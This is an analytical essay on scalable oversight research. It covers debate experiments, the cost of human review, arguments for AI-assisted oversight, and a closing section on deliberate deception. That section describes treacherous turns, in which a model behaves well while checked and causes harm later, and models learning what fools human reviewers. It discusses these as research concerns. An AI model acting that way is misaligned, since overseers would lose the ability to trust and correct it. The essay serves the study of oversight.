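Irving and Askell suggest that debate may help only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Above it, debate removes biases and adds reasoning the judge couldn't have done alone, while below it, debate rewards arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. If so, modest training could make debate useful rather than harmful, and experiments with untrained raters would be misleading. They call this only an intuition and note that the threshold might vary by question.

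Later experiments give this account mixed support. The best unaided participants in the sandwiching study did about as well as groups with an AI assistant, so hiring matters a lot. But Parrish and colleagues selected better judges and gave them more time, and arguments still didn't help them. On GPQA, people who were educated, well paid and unhurried still did badly outside their own fields. Hiring them for questions in their fields would help, but that would replace the raters with specialists without improving the original raters' ability.

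### Oversight as a cost

A rater who can't judge an answer in ten minutes may be able to judge it in ten hours. Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this case is more central to oversight research. People could eventually understand any one of a model's actions, but they don't have the resources to investigate them all. Better oversight methods reduce the resources needed to reach a given quality of judgement.

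Suppose a laboratory has $10 million to check a million actions by a coding model, and its reviewers cost $60 an hour. It can afford ten minutes per action. If one action introduces a security flaw that any of the reviewers could find in five hours, they will probably miss it. Reviewing every action for five hours would cost $300 million.

The budget for each action also depends on how many ratings training needs. If a later model learned equally well from 25,000 ratings, the same $10 million would pay for more than six hours of work on each, enough to find the flaw. Shlegeris thinks researchers often neglect the possibility that training will use fewer and much more expensive ratings. A commenter cited a study in which larger reinforcement learning models learned from fewer examples, though in a multi-agent setting.

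Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. A laboratory may be unable to afford enough ratings, or the ratings may arrive too late to be useful. OpenAI's 2019 summarization project had the second problem because it collected ratings while the model was still training.

This view fits a wide range of cases, from summaries of whole books to mathematical proofs. It also changes what researchers should simulate. Shlegeris recommends imagining researchers who can produce a few good ratings themselves, slowly and at great expense, as well as researchers who cannot understand the task at all. Shlegeris explained to a commenter that the reviewer only needs to know how good the proposed solution is, not what the best solution is.

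Shlegeris accepts that, for sufficiently subtle actions, a check that costs more than the whole project is in practice the same as an impossible one. But he argues that early dangerous models probably won't be far enough ahead of people to act that subtly. Another commenter supported the quantitative view but pointed to obfuscated arguments, which are so long that even an honest expert may be unable to find the faulty step. Paying for more hours may not help with these. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a matter of degree in another sense. It models how the success of oversight changes with the capability gap, though its overseers are weaker AI systems, not people.

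### From failed raters to AI assistance

AI-assisted oversight has become part of the plans of large laboratories. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* lists it as a central feature of plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People sometimes support such plans by pointing to what went wrong with human raters. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Raters approved many wrong outputs.
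2. They did so because people can't judge such outputs unaided, even under good conditions.
3. As models improve, more of their outputs will be like this.
4. A model trained on judgements that miss an error can learn to make that error.
5. AI assistance can supply what people lack, and nothing else can do so at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, people will need AI assistance to supervise more capable models.

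The weak premise is the second, because hurried contractors often fail at tasks that better-supported people can manage. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident that a task is beyond people without specialist training. Hurried raters would fail 95% of the time if that is true and 90% of the time if it is false. After seeing them fail, the researcher should be only slightly more confident:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

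With plenty of time, good pay and a search engine, participants might fail only 20% of the time if the task didn't need specialist training. The same calculation then gives 83%. One careful experiment like GPQA can therefore provide stronger evidence than many failures under bad conditions.

The conclusion can hold without the second premise, because the third has other support. The 2018 proposals never relied on rater failures, and models have since outscored specialists on GPQA. Rater experience does support the fourth premise well. Training can reward a model for making an error that raters share, whatever the cause, and OpenAI had seen this happen with copied summaries.

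The fifth premise needs more argument than it usually gets. Better hiring is sometimes cheaper than an assistant, and a proof checker can replace some human reading without giving anyone advice. Yudkowsky and Hubinger, both then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised another alternative in comments on a draft of Cotra's post, where they were more hopeful about uncovering a model's internal reasoning than about applying better outside pressure. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but that nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it.

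Assistance also helps only if people can evaluate it more easily than the original work. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike gives "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that this stops being true once a system optimizes for what looks good to human reviewers, because it also learns what fools them. Another commenter thought it was very unclear how serious this problem would be for alignment research. When an audience member questioned the principle during *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said this was "exactly the right question" and that the talk would defend the claim for academic research, including alignment.

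Leike had also asked whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the judge can't run it. OpenAI's later test with competition programs suggests that judging can be only slightly easier. Judging work is easier than producing it when the judge can check a quotation or run a test, but this may not be true of research whose value won't be apparent for years.

Even a clear need for assistance doesn't make the assistant trustworthy. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which the argument that a system is safe depends partly on trusting other AI systems. A common answer, given by a commenter on Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), is to monitor the next generation of models with today's, which the commenter considers fairly smart and very aligned. That would solve the problem if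 people can establish that today's models are trustworthy. An assistant that merely agrees with its supervisors' mistakes would not help.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

A model can mislead people without intending to. Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. The summarizer that copied sentences fits this description. It had learned what raters liked, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything.

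Some of Cotra's readers worried most about a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it detects that people are checking, then causes harm once it is free to do so. Experience with ordinary errors may be a poor guide to this danger. Participants in the sandwiching study could sometimes catch their assistant contradicting itself, but a model that was deliberately hiding something would try to avoid such contradictions.

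The debate experiments come closer, because researchers told some advisers and debaters to defend false answers. But the judges knew that someone might be lying, and the liars had no reason to behave honestly during the experiment and lie afterward. An experiment in which the adviser lies half the time can't show how people would treat an adviser that had been right in every previous test.

Hubinger's comments on the draft make a similar distinction about tools for inspecting models. Training may happen to favour a model that looks good when inspected with these tools, but Hubinger thought a good overseer could usually manage this because the training process isn't intelligent. He thought a model that was trying to deceive its overseer would be much harder to handle, so the aim should be to avoid training one. Cotra was more cautious about using the tools to select models, because selection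 could make them less reliable. Almost all the evidence from paid raters concerns mistakes that training rewards by accident, which Hubinger considered manageable.

In reply to the worry about treachery, Cotra argued that most other practical research didn't address it directly either. She added that models would probably show smaller, less dangerous forms of deception first, and that researchers with experience of real models would be better placed to study them. She also thought a significant share of the risk came from more mundane failures, such as training on judgements that reward the wrong thing. This last reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a prediction about how deception will develop. But it supports the research only as a way to address ordinary errors, and a method tested on those errors might not catch a model that was planning to deceive.

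Yudkowsky did see a use for people of different abilities. Researchers could build a system that avoids fooling people who are easy to fool, then ask people who are harder to fool whether it had succeeded. This would be informative only if the system was not too capable and researchers didn't try too many times. With enough attempts, they might find a method whose mistakes fool both groups.

Yudkowsky was much less willing than Cotra to assume that a successful method would keep working with stronger models. He thought it might have worked only because the model couldn't yet predict human psychology in detail, training had put little pressure on the judges, or the test questions resembled those in training. He wanted researchers to state such conditions explicitly, and Cotra didn't dispute them in the exchange. The published post describes Yudkowsky's attitude to this kind of research as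 "cautious relative optimism".

Hubinger also worried that researchers would spend most of their time on the details of a particular product, such as a medical adviser, and suggested asking them to make GPT-3 honest instead. Cotra answered that this might lead them to correct mistakes people could already notice easily, when the interesting cases were those where the model had something to add to human judgement. Hubinger thought this was a good point and became more favourable to the proposal. They agreed that the 2020 summarization project was a good example of the research they wanted.
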